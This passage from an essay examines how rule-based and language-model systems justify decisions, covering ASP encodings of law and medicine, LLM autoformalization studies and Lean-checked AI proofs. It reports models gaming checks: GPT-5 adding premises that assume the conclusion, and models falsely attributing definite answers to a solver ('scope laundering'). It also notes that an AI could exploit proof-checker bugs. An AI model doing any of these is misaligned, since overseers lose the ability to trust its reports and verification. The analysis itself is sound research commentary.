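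Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging figures in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*. They held a workshop for 30 people, 23 of them jurists, and then asked them to encode legal texts. Only 14 did so accurately. Those 14 then encoded seven passages of Italian law and exchanged their work for feedback and correction. After that, the average error rate on example cases was 6%. Cristani and colleagues expect the rate would have been higher if different people had encoded the laws and the test cases.

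One of the printed encodings contains two errors. Article 575 of Italy's Criminal Code punishes homicide with at least 21 years in prison, but the encoding sets the sentence at exactly 21 years. It also spells the name of the basic punishment one way in the rule that produces it and another way in the rule that uses it. A computer would treat the two spellings as unrelated terms, so the rules as printed never lead to a prison sentence. A misspelt name can cause the same trouble in a clinic. If somebody types `alergic(ana)`, the program treats Ana as having no allergy even though the fact is in the file.

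### Correct rules without reasons

Readers may be unable to judge a correct rule if it leaves out the reason behind it. MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating infections and could list the rules behind its advice. One rule prohibited prescribing tetracycline to patients under seven. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he knew what all the words meant but could not understand why the rule was correct. The reason is that tetracycline can permanently stain teeth that are still forming. The rule does not mention teeth, so a trace that cites the rule does not mention them either.

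This matters most in unusual cases. Clancey's analysis of MYCIN, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), points out that experts can break a rule in a difficult situation because they can reason about its justification. A doctor who knows that young children aren't given tetracycline because it stains their teeth might still give it to a six-year-old with a life-threatening infection if no other drug is available. Someone who has only the trace cannot tell whether breaking the rule risks staining the child's teeth or killing the child.

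Rule writers can also encode knowledge in the order of a rule's conditions. Clancey gives the example of a rule that checks the patient's age before checking for alcoholism. The order reflects the belief that young children are probably not alcoholics, but a trace lists only the two conditions, not the belief that connects them. ASP avoids this problem because the order of conditions has no effect on a program's answer sets.

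An ASP programmer could add the reason for the tetracycline rule as further rules about growing teeth and the harm of staining them. The justification would then go one level deeper, but a reader could still ask for the reasons behind the new rules. Lenat and Marcus want such questions to end in first principles, which takes much more writing. Attaching a note to each rule takes less work, and the note can record the rule's source and purpose without the solver having to process them. Clancey came to think that the most useful note describes what was wrong with the previous version of the rule, since people mostly need the reasons when they are about to change something.

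### Two programs based on existing texts

Programmers who encode a published text can at least compare each rule with its source. Tudor and colleagues cite two s(CASP) applications of this kind. One is the chronic heart failure program that Chen and colleagues built in 2016 and that Arias and colleagues used to compare s(CASP) with xclingo. Medical experts wrote the guidelines behind it and computer scientists translated them into ASP, so an error could have entered at either stage.

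The comparison with xclingo showed which warnings a justification contains, but not how often the recommendations match the guidelines or a cardiologist's judgement, which a clinic would most want to know. Guidelines also change, and the tree for a recommendation that was right in 2016 but is now outdated looks the same as the tree for a current one.

The other application, s(LAW), is meant for laws that give an official or a judge some discretion. Its developers tried it on the criteria for admitting pupils to schools in the Madrid region. This showed that such criteria can be written as rules, but not whether a second group of lawyers would have written the same rules.

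The bankruptcy passage in Escher and colleagues' experiment shows why discretion needs special treatment. A student loan can be cancelled if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", and courts in different parts of the United States use different standards to decide what that means. Six of the nine teams without a legal expert simply passed the phrase on to the user. Five of the six mixed teams turned the courts' standards into strict tests, which made the law look harsher than it is. s(CASP) allows a programmer to leave the question open with a pair of rules like those for the donkey:

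```
hardship(P) :- student_loan(P), not no_hardship(P).
no_hardship(P) :- student_loan(P), not hardship(P).
cancel(P) :- student_loan(P), hardship(P).
```

s(CASP) can then justify either outcome, and by marking the answer on hardship as assumed, the justification identifies the point that a judge has to decide. But somebody has to recognise that the phrase is open to interpretation before writing the rules this way, and none of the teams without a legal expert did.

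### Fixing an error in one place

Advocates of explicit rules reasonably reply that such rules can be corrected directly. Once somebody notices that the clinic's program omits methotrexate, a programmer can add one condition to one rule, and the program will take the drug into account for every later patient. A language model has no equivalent rule to edit. Even Colorado's record partly supports the advocates. Much of Citron's evidence comes from release notes in which the state listed defective rules and their corrections, and it could compile that list only because the rules were explicit.

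However, Citron reports that programmers left incorrect rules in place for long periods despite heavy pressure to fix them, and that caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around them. This data could cause new errors once the programmers had fixed the rules. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), Colorado had to repay $9.4 million to the US Department of Agriculture in 2008 because of errors in processing food stamps.

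The system is still in use, and people still complain about it. *Reform the CBMS* (2025), a paper by a Colorado advocacy group, states that many people lost Medicaid coverage when pandemic protections ended because the system failed to recognise documents they had submitted. As in Ana's case, the fact existed but the system treated it as absent. The paper also cites a 2023 audit, which found that more than 85% of people who were refused benefits for not providing information had never been told what information was needed. A justification of the refusal would have named the missing information. Colorado legislation now provides for a redesign by July 2028 that replaces the existing technology.

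Correcting one rule can also change how others apply. Suppose that after Ana's case the clinic adds a rule that treats everyone with an unknown allergy status as allergic. Another rule gives allergic patients a reserve antibiotic, which the hospital wants to save for resistant infections. That second rule now applies to every patient who hasn't been asked about allergies. Clancey observed that the meaning of a term tends to broaden in this way as people add rules. He and his colleagues on MYCIN gave up the idea that rules are independent, and came to regard the collection as something to design and maintain as a whole. The commercial ASP application had much the same problem. Its modules worked separately but not together, and untangling them took three weeks.

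Every correction therefore needs new tests, and tests take a lot of time. Cristani and colleagues found that encoding a page of law took about two hours on average. From this they estimate that writing rules for the whole Italian Criminal Code would take 485 hours. Finding and encoding test cases and running the tests would bring the total to 2,813 hours, or about 23 months of work for one person, so testing would take almost five times as long as writing the rules. The estimate leaves out the time encoders would need to settle disagreements. Even if the true figure were several times higher, a government could afford the work for a law that courts will apply to thousands of people. The same may be true of a guideline for treating heart failure.

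Cyc has no such boundary. Its developers set out to encode common sense, which has no official text to translate and no obvious stopping point, and they have been adding to it for four decades. If writing and checking an assertion took only five minutes, ten million assertions would take one person more than 450 years of full-time work, and Cyc has tens of millions. It also needs more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs to get useful answers from them. Tudor and colleagues want to replace these programs with the few general mechanisms of s(CASP), which would simplify the reasoning but not supply the knowledge.

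Besides language models, programs that learn logical rules from examples can do some of the writing. Tudor and colleagues recommend a family of these programs called FOLD. Given a bird that flies, FOLD learns the rule that birds fly. If the examples also include a penguin that doesn't fly, it adds an exception for penguins. The resulting rules are as explicit as handwritten ones, and a person can read and correct them. But the exceptions depend on the examples. If the data contain no penguins, the program will conclude that penguins fly, and its justification will be that they are birds.

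## What happens when a language model writes the facts or rules?

Language models can do much of the writing that makes rule-based systems expensive. In a hybrid system, a language model turns ordinary text into formal statements and a solver draws the conclusions. A clinic could use a model to extract facts such as `infection(ana)` from the doctor's notes on Ana, then use s(CASP) to make the decision about penicillin. The justification would still show the solver's reasoning, but its premises would come from a neural network.

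### Facts from GPT-3, rules from people

*Reliable Natural Language Understanding with Large Language Models and Answer Set Programming* (Rajasekharan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes STAR, an early system of this kind. GPT-3 extracted the facts, and s(CASP) combined them with rules people had written beforehand to answer the question.

Their main test used QuaRel, a set of 2,771 questions about how physical properties affect one another. In one, Alan's toy car rolls further on a wood floor than on a thick carpet, and the reader has to decide which surface has more resistance. After training on similar questions, GPT-3 extracted the observation that the car went further on the floor, along with the two possible conclusions about friction. Handwritten rules listed which of 19 properties rise together and which move in opposite directions, and s(CASP) could use these to work out that the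 carpet had more friction.

On the test questions, a smaller version of GPT-3 with about 6.7 billion parameters got 63.5% right by itself and 85.2% right as part of STAR. The version with about 175 billion parameters got 90.5% either way. On a second set of questions, the larger version got 93.1% by itself and 90.6% as part of STAR. The rules compensated for the small model's poor reasoning but didn't make the large model more accurate, and today's models reason far better than either.

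The extracted facts did help the researchers find out what had gone wrong. When a question mentioned smoke, for example, GPT-3 sometimes wrote `smoke` as the property where the rules expected `heat`. The researchers could not have seen this mistake if GPT-3 had given only a wrong answer.

In a clinic, a model might write `penicillin_allergy(ana)` when the rule checks `allergic(ana)`. This mismatch could do the same harm as the misspelt `alergic(ana)`. Programmers can prevent this particular error by rejecting any name that is not on an agreed list.

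Rajasekharan and colleagues also built a bot that recommends restaurants. GPT-3's extraction was 89.33% accurate on 500 restaurant descriptions. Without s(CASP), GPT-3 changed facts to fit the customer's request. When asked for an expensive restaurant, it described a cheap one as moderately priced. STAR looks restaurants up in the database, which should prevent this. But in its own sample conversation, a customer asks for at least above-average quality and gets a restaurant with an average customer rating. It is unclear from the transcript whether GPT-3 failed to extract the request or the rules failed to apply it. STAR also uses GPT-3 to phrase its replies, which could introduce errors after the reasoning is finished. s(CASP)'s fixed templates would avoid that, but the English would be clumsier.

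### Joan's seashells

For a third test, Rajasekharan and colleagues chose 91 simple addition and subtraction problems with similar logic. They gave 24 to GPT-3 as examples and tested it on the other 67. It got all 67 right with and without s(CASP). Since the scores were equal, they present the justification as STAR's advantage. They did not measure the quality of the justifications in any of the three tests, but they printed one.

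In that problem, Joan finds 70 seashells, gives some to Sam and has 27 left, and the task is to find how many she gave him. GPT-3 extracted three statements: Joan has 70 shells at the start, she then gives Sam an unknown number, and she has 27 at the end. It wrote the last one as `has(joan,27,2,k)`, where 2 is its place in the order of events and `k` marks something known.

The printed justification reaches the right answer, that Joan gave Sam 43 shells, by subtracting 27 from her original 70. But the 27 comes from the premise `has(sam,27,2,k)`, which means that Sam has 27 shells at the end. That premise is false, since Joan has the 27 shells and Sam has at least 43. The error may be a misprint, because the extracted facts assign the 27 shells to Joan. Rajasekharan and colleagues don't comment on it.

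A reader who checks only the subtraction will find nothing wrong. A simple program could catch the error by looking up each premise in the list of extracted facts, where `has(sam,27,2,k)` does not appear. But if GPT-3 had put that statement in the list, the justification would match the list. A test that scores answers would still give full marks, and only someone who compared the justification with the original story would notice the mistake.

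### What a solver can notice

A solver treats names as arbitrary labels. If a programmer replaced `allergic` with `left_handed` throughout the clinic's program, s(CASP) would make the same recommendations, with the same justifications apart from the name. Only people connect the names with patients and drugs. So if a note records that Ana's mother is allergic to penicillin and the model turns this into `allergic(ana)`, the solver cannot detect the error, because the statement has the right form, fits the rules and concerns a real patient.

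Omissions are worse in ASP than in classical logic, where a translation that skips a sentence usually leaves the question undecided. In ASP, if the language model overlooks an allergy in the middle of a long note, s(CASP) derives `give(ana)`. Except for ASP-Bench, the experiments below use classical logic. Some omissions that only prevent a correct answer in those experiments would produce a harmful recommendation in a clinic's ASP program.

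Solvers can still detect translations that contradict themselves or allow several answers to a question that should have one. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used this to filter translations of reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, each with exactly one correct option. For each question, GPT-4 drafted 20 plans and turned each into a program. The system discarded every program that did not make exactly one option correct, then took a vote among the rest. Accuracy was 78.43%, compared with 45.13% when the vote included every program that ran.

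The system answered 91.7% of the questions, and 85.5% of those answers were right, so about one answer in seven was wrong even though its programs had passed the solver's test. The test also relies on each exam question having exactly one correct option, and there is no guarantee that Ana's notes support exactly one treatment. Ni and colleagues' method no longer improves accuracy for some newer models. Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.43% with the method and 95.65% with an ordinary chain of thought.

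### Whole programs

Language models have also become much better at writing the rules. *ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) gives 58.5% as the best reported accuracy on NL-ASP-200, an earlier collection of 200 problems to translate into ASP. That figure may be too low. According to Szeider, such tests compared the generated text with a reference program, and the collection's creators acknowledged that this rejects three out of four correct programs that are written differently from the reference.

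ASP-Bench consists of 64 problems, each in an easy and a hard version, on subjects such as nurse rosters, hospital matching and exam timetables. Szeider ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an agent that could run code, call clingo and revise its program in response to error messages and failed tests. The agent solved all 128 problems in every run, two for each easy problem and three for each hard one. The hard problems took an average of 7.7 rounds of running code, and the hardest, a DNA assembly problem, took 26. In one run on a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, clingo could not find a solution with four disks. The agent tested its rules on one to three disks, found that they worked and then made the program more efficient.

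Each problem comes with a validator, a script that checks whether the program's solution meets the requirements and, where relevant, equals the known optimum. The validator never looks at the rules. One of the easy problems is a puzzle about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Alice calls Bob a knave, Bob claims that Alice and Charlie are of the same type, and Charlie calls Alice a knight. The only solution is that Bob is a knight and the other two are knaves. The program that Szeider prints derives this from rules about who could have made each statement, but a validator that sees only the solution would also accept this program:

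```
knave(alice).
knight(bob).
knave(charlie).
```

If a user asked s(CASP) why Alice is a knave, the explanation would be that it is a fact in the program. Szeider does not report that Claude wrote a fact like this. A correct solution is enough for a puzzle that people solve only once, but a clinic needs rules that will also be right for next year's patients. If a generated program left out the exception for allergies, it would still pass every test in which no patient had an allergy.

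ASP-Bench is also easier in some ways than translating a guideline or a statute. Its descriptions spell out the requirements and the form of the output, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write them. But many of the programs need choice rules, aggregates or optimisation, which s(CASP) does not support. A hospital could get a working program from an agent and still lack a tool to justify the program's answers.

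### Convenient premises

When a model writes the premises as well as the proof, it can make the proof succeed by choosing convenient premises. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 problems, each with a few premises in English and a statement to prove or refute. The models translated each problem into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs, and then wrote the proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof follows from the premises as the model wrote them, but not that those premises match the English.

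In the baseline condition, the models chose their own answers. In a second condition, Kim and colleagues told them which answer to prove, asking once for a proof that each problem's statement was true and once for a proof that it was false. Faithful premises should not support both proofs, unless the problem contradicts itself. A third condition put more pressure on the models by hinting that a literal translation might not be enough and giving no example of how to report failure. Kim and colleagues ran each condition three times.

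They found no systematic gaming. In the baseline condition, 94 to 98% of the models' definite answers were correct, and models that could not prove the requested answer generally reported failure. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, examined 124 wrong answers and rated 95 of the translations faithful. Under pressure, 17 of 49 translations were unfaithful, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two conditions combined. A valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer, so the 95 probably include ambiguous or faulty problems as well as mistranslations that the judge missed.

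Kim and colleagues then split the work into two steps. The model first translated the problem, then received the finished translation with instructions to prove the statement without changing anything. GPT-5 added premises in the second step in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, the added premises assumed the conclusion, and in another 12 they introduced a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Additions were more common after failed attempts at a proof. A program can easily catch them by comparing the premises before and after the second step.

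DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever added premises, and its mistakes came earlier, in the translation. In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the statement to prove is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule that connects winning in a city with winning at the Games held there. GPT-5 treated the city and the event as separate, could not connect them, and added the conclusion as a premise. It then answered "Uncertain" even though Lean had accepted its proof.

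DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a win at the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its chain of thought included a statement that this reading would make the theorem trivial. Lean accepted the proof, the answer matched the key, and the judge missed the mistranslation. A person who compared the English premise with the formula could have seen that the formula left out Tokyo.

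When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found six missed errors and some false alarms. The low rate of gaming therefore reflects only what the judge detected, and they warn that some correct answers may also rest on unfaithful translations. The translations also varied between runs. In one run, "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a claim about at least one person, and in another, a claim about everyone.

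### What a contract leaves unsaid

In legal texts, a faithful translation may not contain enough to reach the conclusion a lawyer would draw. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a clause with a statement, and the system has to decide whether the clause implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. Wang and colleagues took the examples from an existing dataset and relabelled them according to strict logic, which moved 89 of them from "implies" or "contradicts" to "neither".

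One clause, for example, allows the recipient to use information solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed. To conclude that the recipient may not use it for any purpose not in the agreement, a reader must also assume that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Two annotators trained in formal reasoning agreed on only 81% of the examples, mostly because they differed over whether a clause gave enough support.

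Wang and colleagues asked five models to answer directly and then to translate the examples into logical formulas. A solver called Z3 worked out the answers from these formulas. They also asked each model to report what the solver would conclude from its formulas. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | Direct answer | Model's report of the solver's answer | Actual solver |
|---|---|---|---|
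| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always answering "neither" would have scored 48%. The solver did worse than the model's report in every row, partly because some of the models' code did not work. After three rounds of repair, 28.7% of Llama's programs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were still unusable, though none of Claude's were. The solver also does not use common sense to fill gaps, so it often answered "neither" when the clause did imply the statement.

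That strictness has a benefit that the accuracy figures don't show. When Claude answered directly, 20.3% of its answers were "implied" when the correct answer was "neither", compared with 3.9% when it used the solver. The solver cut this kind of error by more than half for each of the five models. Someone relying on a contract may well prefer an unnecessary "neither" to being told of an obligation that does not exist.

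Z3's inferences are valid, so the solver's remaining errors of this kind must come from what the models wrote or from debatable labels. Some models invented premises. For example, one clause obliges a party to return materials on request, but the translation added permissions and a duty that would outlast the contract. These additions are understandable, because Wang and colleagues had told the models to write down the assumptions that contracts normally carry, but the solver treats an invented duty the same way as one quoted from the contract.

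The gap between the last two columns points to another danger, which is that the models often reported a definite answer as if the solver had produced it, when the real solver returned "neither". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering" and found it in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding unusable programs lowers the Qwen figure to 28.6%. A reader who is told that a solver reached a conclusion should therefore ask for the solver's own output.

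When assumptions are missing, Wang and colleagues propose that the solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would turn "neither" into a definite answer, and that a lawyer accept or reject that set. In the example above, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. This would be much less work than checking a whole formalisation, but Wang and colleagues haven't tested it yet.

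### Translating back

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried to check translations of 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife laws automatically, without a correct version to compare them with. A language model translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver checks whether the two formulas are logically equivalent. If they are not, a model tries to identify the faulty step and repair it.

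Without repair, between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the body of law. When GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed and repaired its own translations, the pass rates rose to between 78.9% and 85.7%. GPT-5.2 diagnosed errors poorly, nearly always attributing them to the first translation. When Claude diagnosed the errors in its place, 90.7% of the traffic rules and 94.7% of the wildlife rules passed.

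Passing is only moderate evidence of a good translation. Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare each original rule with the English version of its formula. Across all their repair methods, the model classed the two texts as unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. The model is unreliable on legal language, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

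The method cannot catch an omission that appears in both formulas. Suppose a guideline recommends penicillin unless the patient is allergic or takes methotrexate, and the model leaves methotrexate out of the formula. The formula then translates back into English as "unless the patient is allergic", which produces the same formula. The solver compares only the formulas, so it reports a match, but a pharmacist comparing the two English sentences would spot the difference.

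Exceptions were also among the main causes of trouble in the 26 rules that no repair method could fix in at least one experiment. The English version sometimes turned an exception into a positive rule, and the next translation then reversed its meaning. Amrollahi and colleagues also translated each rule by itself, although a statute may put the exception in another section. These weaknesses are serious for generating ASP programs, because rules with exceptions are a main reason for using ASP.

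### A second opinion from a grammar

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks a language model's translation of a sentence into logic without using a language model as the judge. It analyses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a broad grammar that linguists wrote by hand, and converts the possible readings into formulas by fixed rules. A solver then checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that all the students read the same book or that each read some book, and FOL-Proof accepts a formula for either reading. If it finds no match, it rejects the formula only after a complete search of the readings it can handle, and otherwise abstains.

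In the first tests, Clark and Katz planted single errors in correct formulas, such as a reversed "if-then" or "some" in place of "all". FOL-Proof made no mistakes on more than 60,000 formulas. It also made none on 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas, half of them wrong. On those pairs, the best language model judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but also about half of the wrong ones. All the language model judges were small, and current large models might do considerably better.

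FOL-Proof's verdicts on translations by three small language models agreed with the reference answers at least 99.7% of the time. In all of its few errors on the long sentences and on PrOntoQA, a set of reasoning problems, it accepted a wrong translation. Five of these errors came from sentences of the form "Some A is not P", where it certified a formula that means "No A is P". The grammar allows this reading, though people hardly ever intend it. In a clinic, a sentence meaning that some patients are not allergic to penicillin could become a certified rule that no patients are allergic to it. Clark and Katz point out that their accuracy would reach 100% if they counted such readings as legitimate, but a doctor could not safely do so.

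They also tested a program that answered reasoning questions only when FOL-Proof had certified the question and every premise. All of its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter, 70.2% in RuleTaker and 56.7% in PrOntoQA, because a single uncertified premise was enough to prevent an answer. When the program skipped certification and used the first translation that would run, it answered 76.5% of all ProofWriter questions correctly, but about 15% of the answers it gave were wrong. A clinic could reasonably choose to require certification if its staff had time to handle the cases that the program declined.

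FOL-Proof can also help with repairs. Clark and Katz took 500 rejected translations and gave the model three new attempts at each. Telling it to try again produced a certified formula in 4.8% of cases, and giving it a short diagnosis of the error raised this to 22.8%. Showing it formulas derived from the grammar raised the rate to 62.6%, but in those cases the grammar had already produced most of the translation.

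All of these sentences come from benchmarks written in regular, restricted English, and Clark and Katz had to write separate settings for different benchmarks. The clauses in Wang and colleagues' contracts are much longer and less regular. FOL-Proof also uses classical logic, so it would need an extension before it could check an ASP rule that contains `not allergic(P)`.

For now, a person has to compare the formal statements with the text. Amrollahi and colleagues advise against using their translations in medical devices and other safety-critical systems unless an expert in formal methods has reviewed them, even if the translations pass the check. They also consider it impractical to check large bodies of law by hand, because their formulas use a vocabulary of nearly 200 terms.

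STAR's division of labour leaves less to check. If experts write and test the clinic's rules once, and the language model only extracts facts, a nurse has just a few statements to compare with Ana's notes. This comparison would expose a false statement, such as one that lists her mother's allergy as Ana's. The nurse also has to read the notes for anything the model left out, because checking the extracted facts would not reveal a missing one.

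## Can a language model give an explanation that a machine can check?

A language model can supply facts or rules for a solver, but it can also write the reasoning itself in a formal language, so that a program can check every step. The advocates overlook this when they contrast symbolic and neural systems. Whether a machine can check an argument depends on the language it is written in, and a neural network can write in a formal language just as a person can.

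Lean, the proof checker that Kim and colleagues used, shows how this works. Without the lines that declare the names, the argument for Ana's penicillin looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem give_ana
    (rule : ∀ p, Infection p → ¬ Allergic p → Give p)
    (infected : Infection ana)
    (no_allergy : ¬ Allergic ana) :
    Give ana :=
  rule ana infected no_allergy
```

The symbols `∀`, `→` and `¬` mean "for every", "if ... then" and "not". The lines in brackets are premises, `Give ana` is the conclusion, and the last line is the proof. The proof applies the rule to Ana and supplies the two premises it requires. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that each part of the proof matches what the rule requires. If the proof used a premise about Ben's infection instead of Ana's, the kernel would reject it.

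*Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether a proof came from a mathematician or from a language model that guessed a thousand times. Certificates from ASP solvers work on the same principle.

Unlike ASP, Lean never infers `¬ Allergic ana` just because no allergy is listed, so somebody has to state it as a premise, where a reader can see it.

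### The permanent and the determinant

In November 2026, language models used Lean in settling VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two formulas for a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of an n-by-n grid can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Valiant conjectured that no such method exists for the permanent.

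Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs on the same day. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some positive constant c, and OpenAI's proof gives a bound of the same form with exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3. A fixed power n^k equals exp(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for every k, so no fixed power of n operations is enough to compute the permanent.

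*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof consists of a 70-page paper and 324 Lean files with about 73,000 lines. An internal version of Claude found the proof and wrote the paper and the Lean files. No mathematician had worked through the proof when it came out, and nobody had to in order to know that it was valid. Aaronson writes that Lean certifies such proofs to a level considerably beyond what journals normally demand.

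### What stays outside the check

Lean checks the proof of the formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement means VP ≠ VNP. That depends on definitions, such as what counts as a circuit (a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications). If the definition accidentally left out multiplication, no circuit could compute the permanent of a grid larger than one by one, so the theorem would be trivial, and Lean would still accept its proof.

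The paper's title, "VP ≠ VNP over every field", needs careful reading. A field is a number system with the usual arithmetic, and Aaronson's account of the bounds excludes fields in which 1 + 1 = 0. Addition and subtraction are the same in those fields, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A proof that covers them has to use another formula there, which the reader would have to look up.

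Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural-looking Lean version covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement but will reject any proof of it.

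A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean can then accept a proof of it. Suppose a clinic's programmer defines `Allergic` so that it is false of everybody. Lean will accept a proof that no allergic patient gets penicillin, even if patients with allergies do get it.

Sometimes the Lean code does not state the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. Xena counts about 38 such cases among 290 OpenAI results from October 2026, though OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated those theorems. In one of these papers, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary.

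Checking a statement can also be a lot of work. The AI company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem says, and Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. A wrong entry in the list would probably leave out a real group, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. A successful proof is weaker evidence that the definitions are right for a theorem like VP ≠ VNP, where a wrong definition could make the proof easier.

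A reader can also inspect the axioms a proof uses, which Lean accepts without proof. According to Lean's manual, false or contradictory axioms undermine the foundations of proofs. Three standard axioms are safe, but anyone can add more. Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, which can prove anything. Lean records which axioms each proof depends on, so a reader can spot added axioms and uses of `sorry`. According to the manual, this record also shows which proofs rely on the whole compiler instead of the much smaller kernel.

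Two projects on the P versus NP problem show why the record matters. The problem is whether every question whose solutions a computer can test in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Mintpath advertises a machine-verified proof in *p-neq-np-lean* that the answer is no. The proof contains no `sorry` but adds two axioms, which Mintpath describes as classical results with published proofs. Arthanari (2026) announces the opposite result in *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP*. They cannot both be right, and Aaronson still treats the problem as open. Lean could accept both files if their axioms or definitions differ, so a reader learns very little from the label "machine-verified" alone.

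Finally, the kernel may have bugs. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) notes that earlier bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions Nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language, which is unlikely to have the same bugs. But running any checker on a huge proof takes a powerful computer. According to Xena, compiling Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem required a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

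AI results with machine-checked proofs have a good record so far. Aaronson reported in November 2026 that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been withdrawn. The withdrawn results included three of OpenAI's October papers, which had a sign error.

### Away from mathematics

Once mathematicians have checked a definition, thousands of proofs can use it. A clinic needs premises about Ana, and no library contains those.

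Language models can still put a wide range of questions into formal language. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs for the solver Z3, read its output and revise the programs before answering. They used 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, including reading comprehension and medical exam questions. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, went from 85.6% correct per attempt to 97.0%. The share of problems it got right in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. The largest model, with 27 billion, rose from 99.1% to 99.5%.

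To prove a claim in this system, a model has to show that the premises are consistent and that adding the claim's negation makes them inconsistent. The consistency requirement rules out proofs from contradictory premises. But Ganguly and colleagues point out that a solver checks only what it receives. A medical exam question rarely contains all the medical knowledge needed to answer it, so the model has to add some as premises, and Z3 cannot check whether those premises are true.

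A formal proof also does not show what influenced the model. If the line about the senior doctor leads a model to recommend penicillin for Ana, the model can still write the Lean proof above, with true premises and no mention of the doctor.

A clinic could limit the damage by releasing penicillin only when a checker accepts a proof from the clinic's rules and the patient's file. The rules would require a negative allergy test. Ben's file lists an allergy, so the model could not produce an acceptable proof for him, whatever the senior doctor prefers. Hidden influences could still lead the model to withhold a proof from someone who should get the drug, such as a patient without private insurance. Staff could detect this by running s(CASP) on the same rules and files, since it would search for a proof of the recommendation without relying on the model.

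### Checking the arithmetic and auditing the rest

Much reasoning mixes calculation with judgement. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a chain of thought into a list of steps, checks what it can by running code, and uses a language model to check the rest.

Suppose a language model calculates a drug dose for Ana in a chain of thought. One step multiplies 15 milligrams per kilogram by 60 kilograms to get 900 milligrams. VeryTrace writes this step as code, runs it and compares the result with the one in the chain. It also checks that each step relies only on stated premises and earlier steps, and that numerical limits, such as a maximum dose, hold throughout. Another step concludes that the higher dose applies because Ana's infection is severe. No calculation can settle that, so an auditing language model checks whether the conclusion follows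 from the premises, and whether the final answer follows from the steps. If any check fails, the original model gets a description of the error and tries again, up to five times.

A translator that has seen the chain of thought might omit a requirement that the chain violates. VeryTrace therefore has a language model extract the facts and requirements from the question alone, before another step translates the chain. This raised the success rate from 88.4% to 94.7% on a set of small robot-planning tasks but made little difference on puzzles about family relationships.

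Zhong and colleagues compared VeryTrace with the model alone and with Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions to check its own answer. These are the shares of correct answers when Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking did all the work, including the audits:

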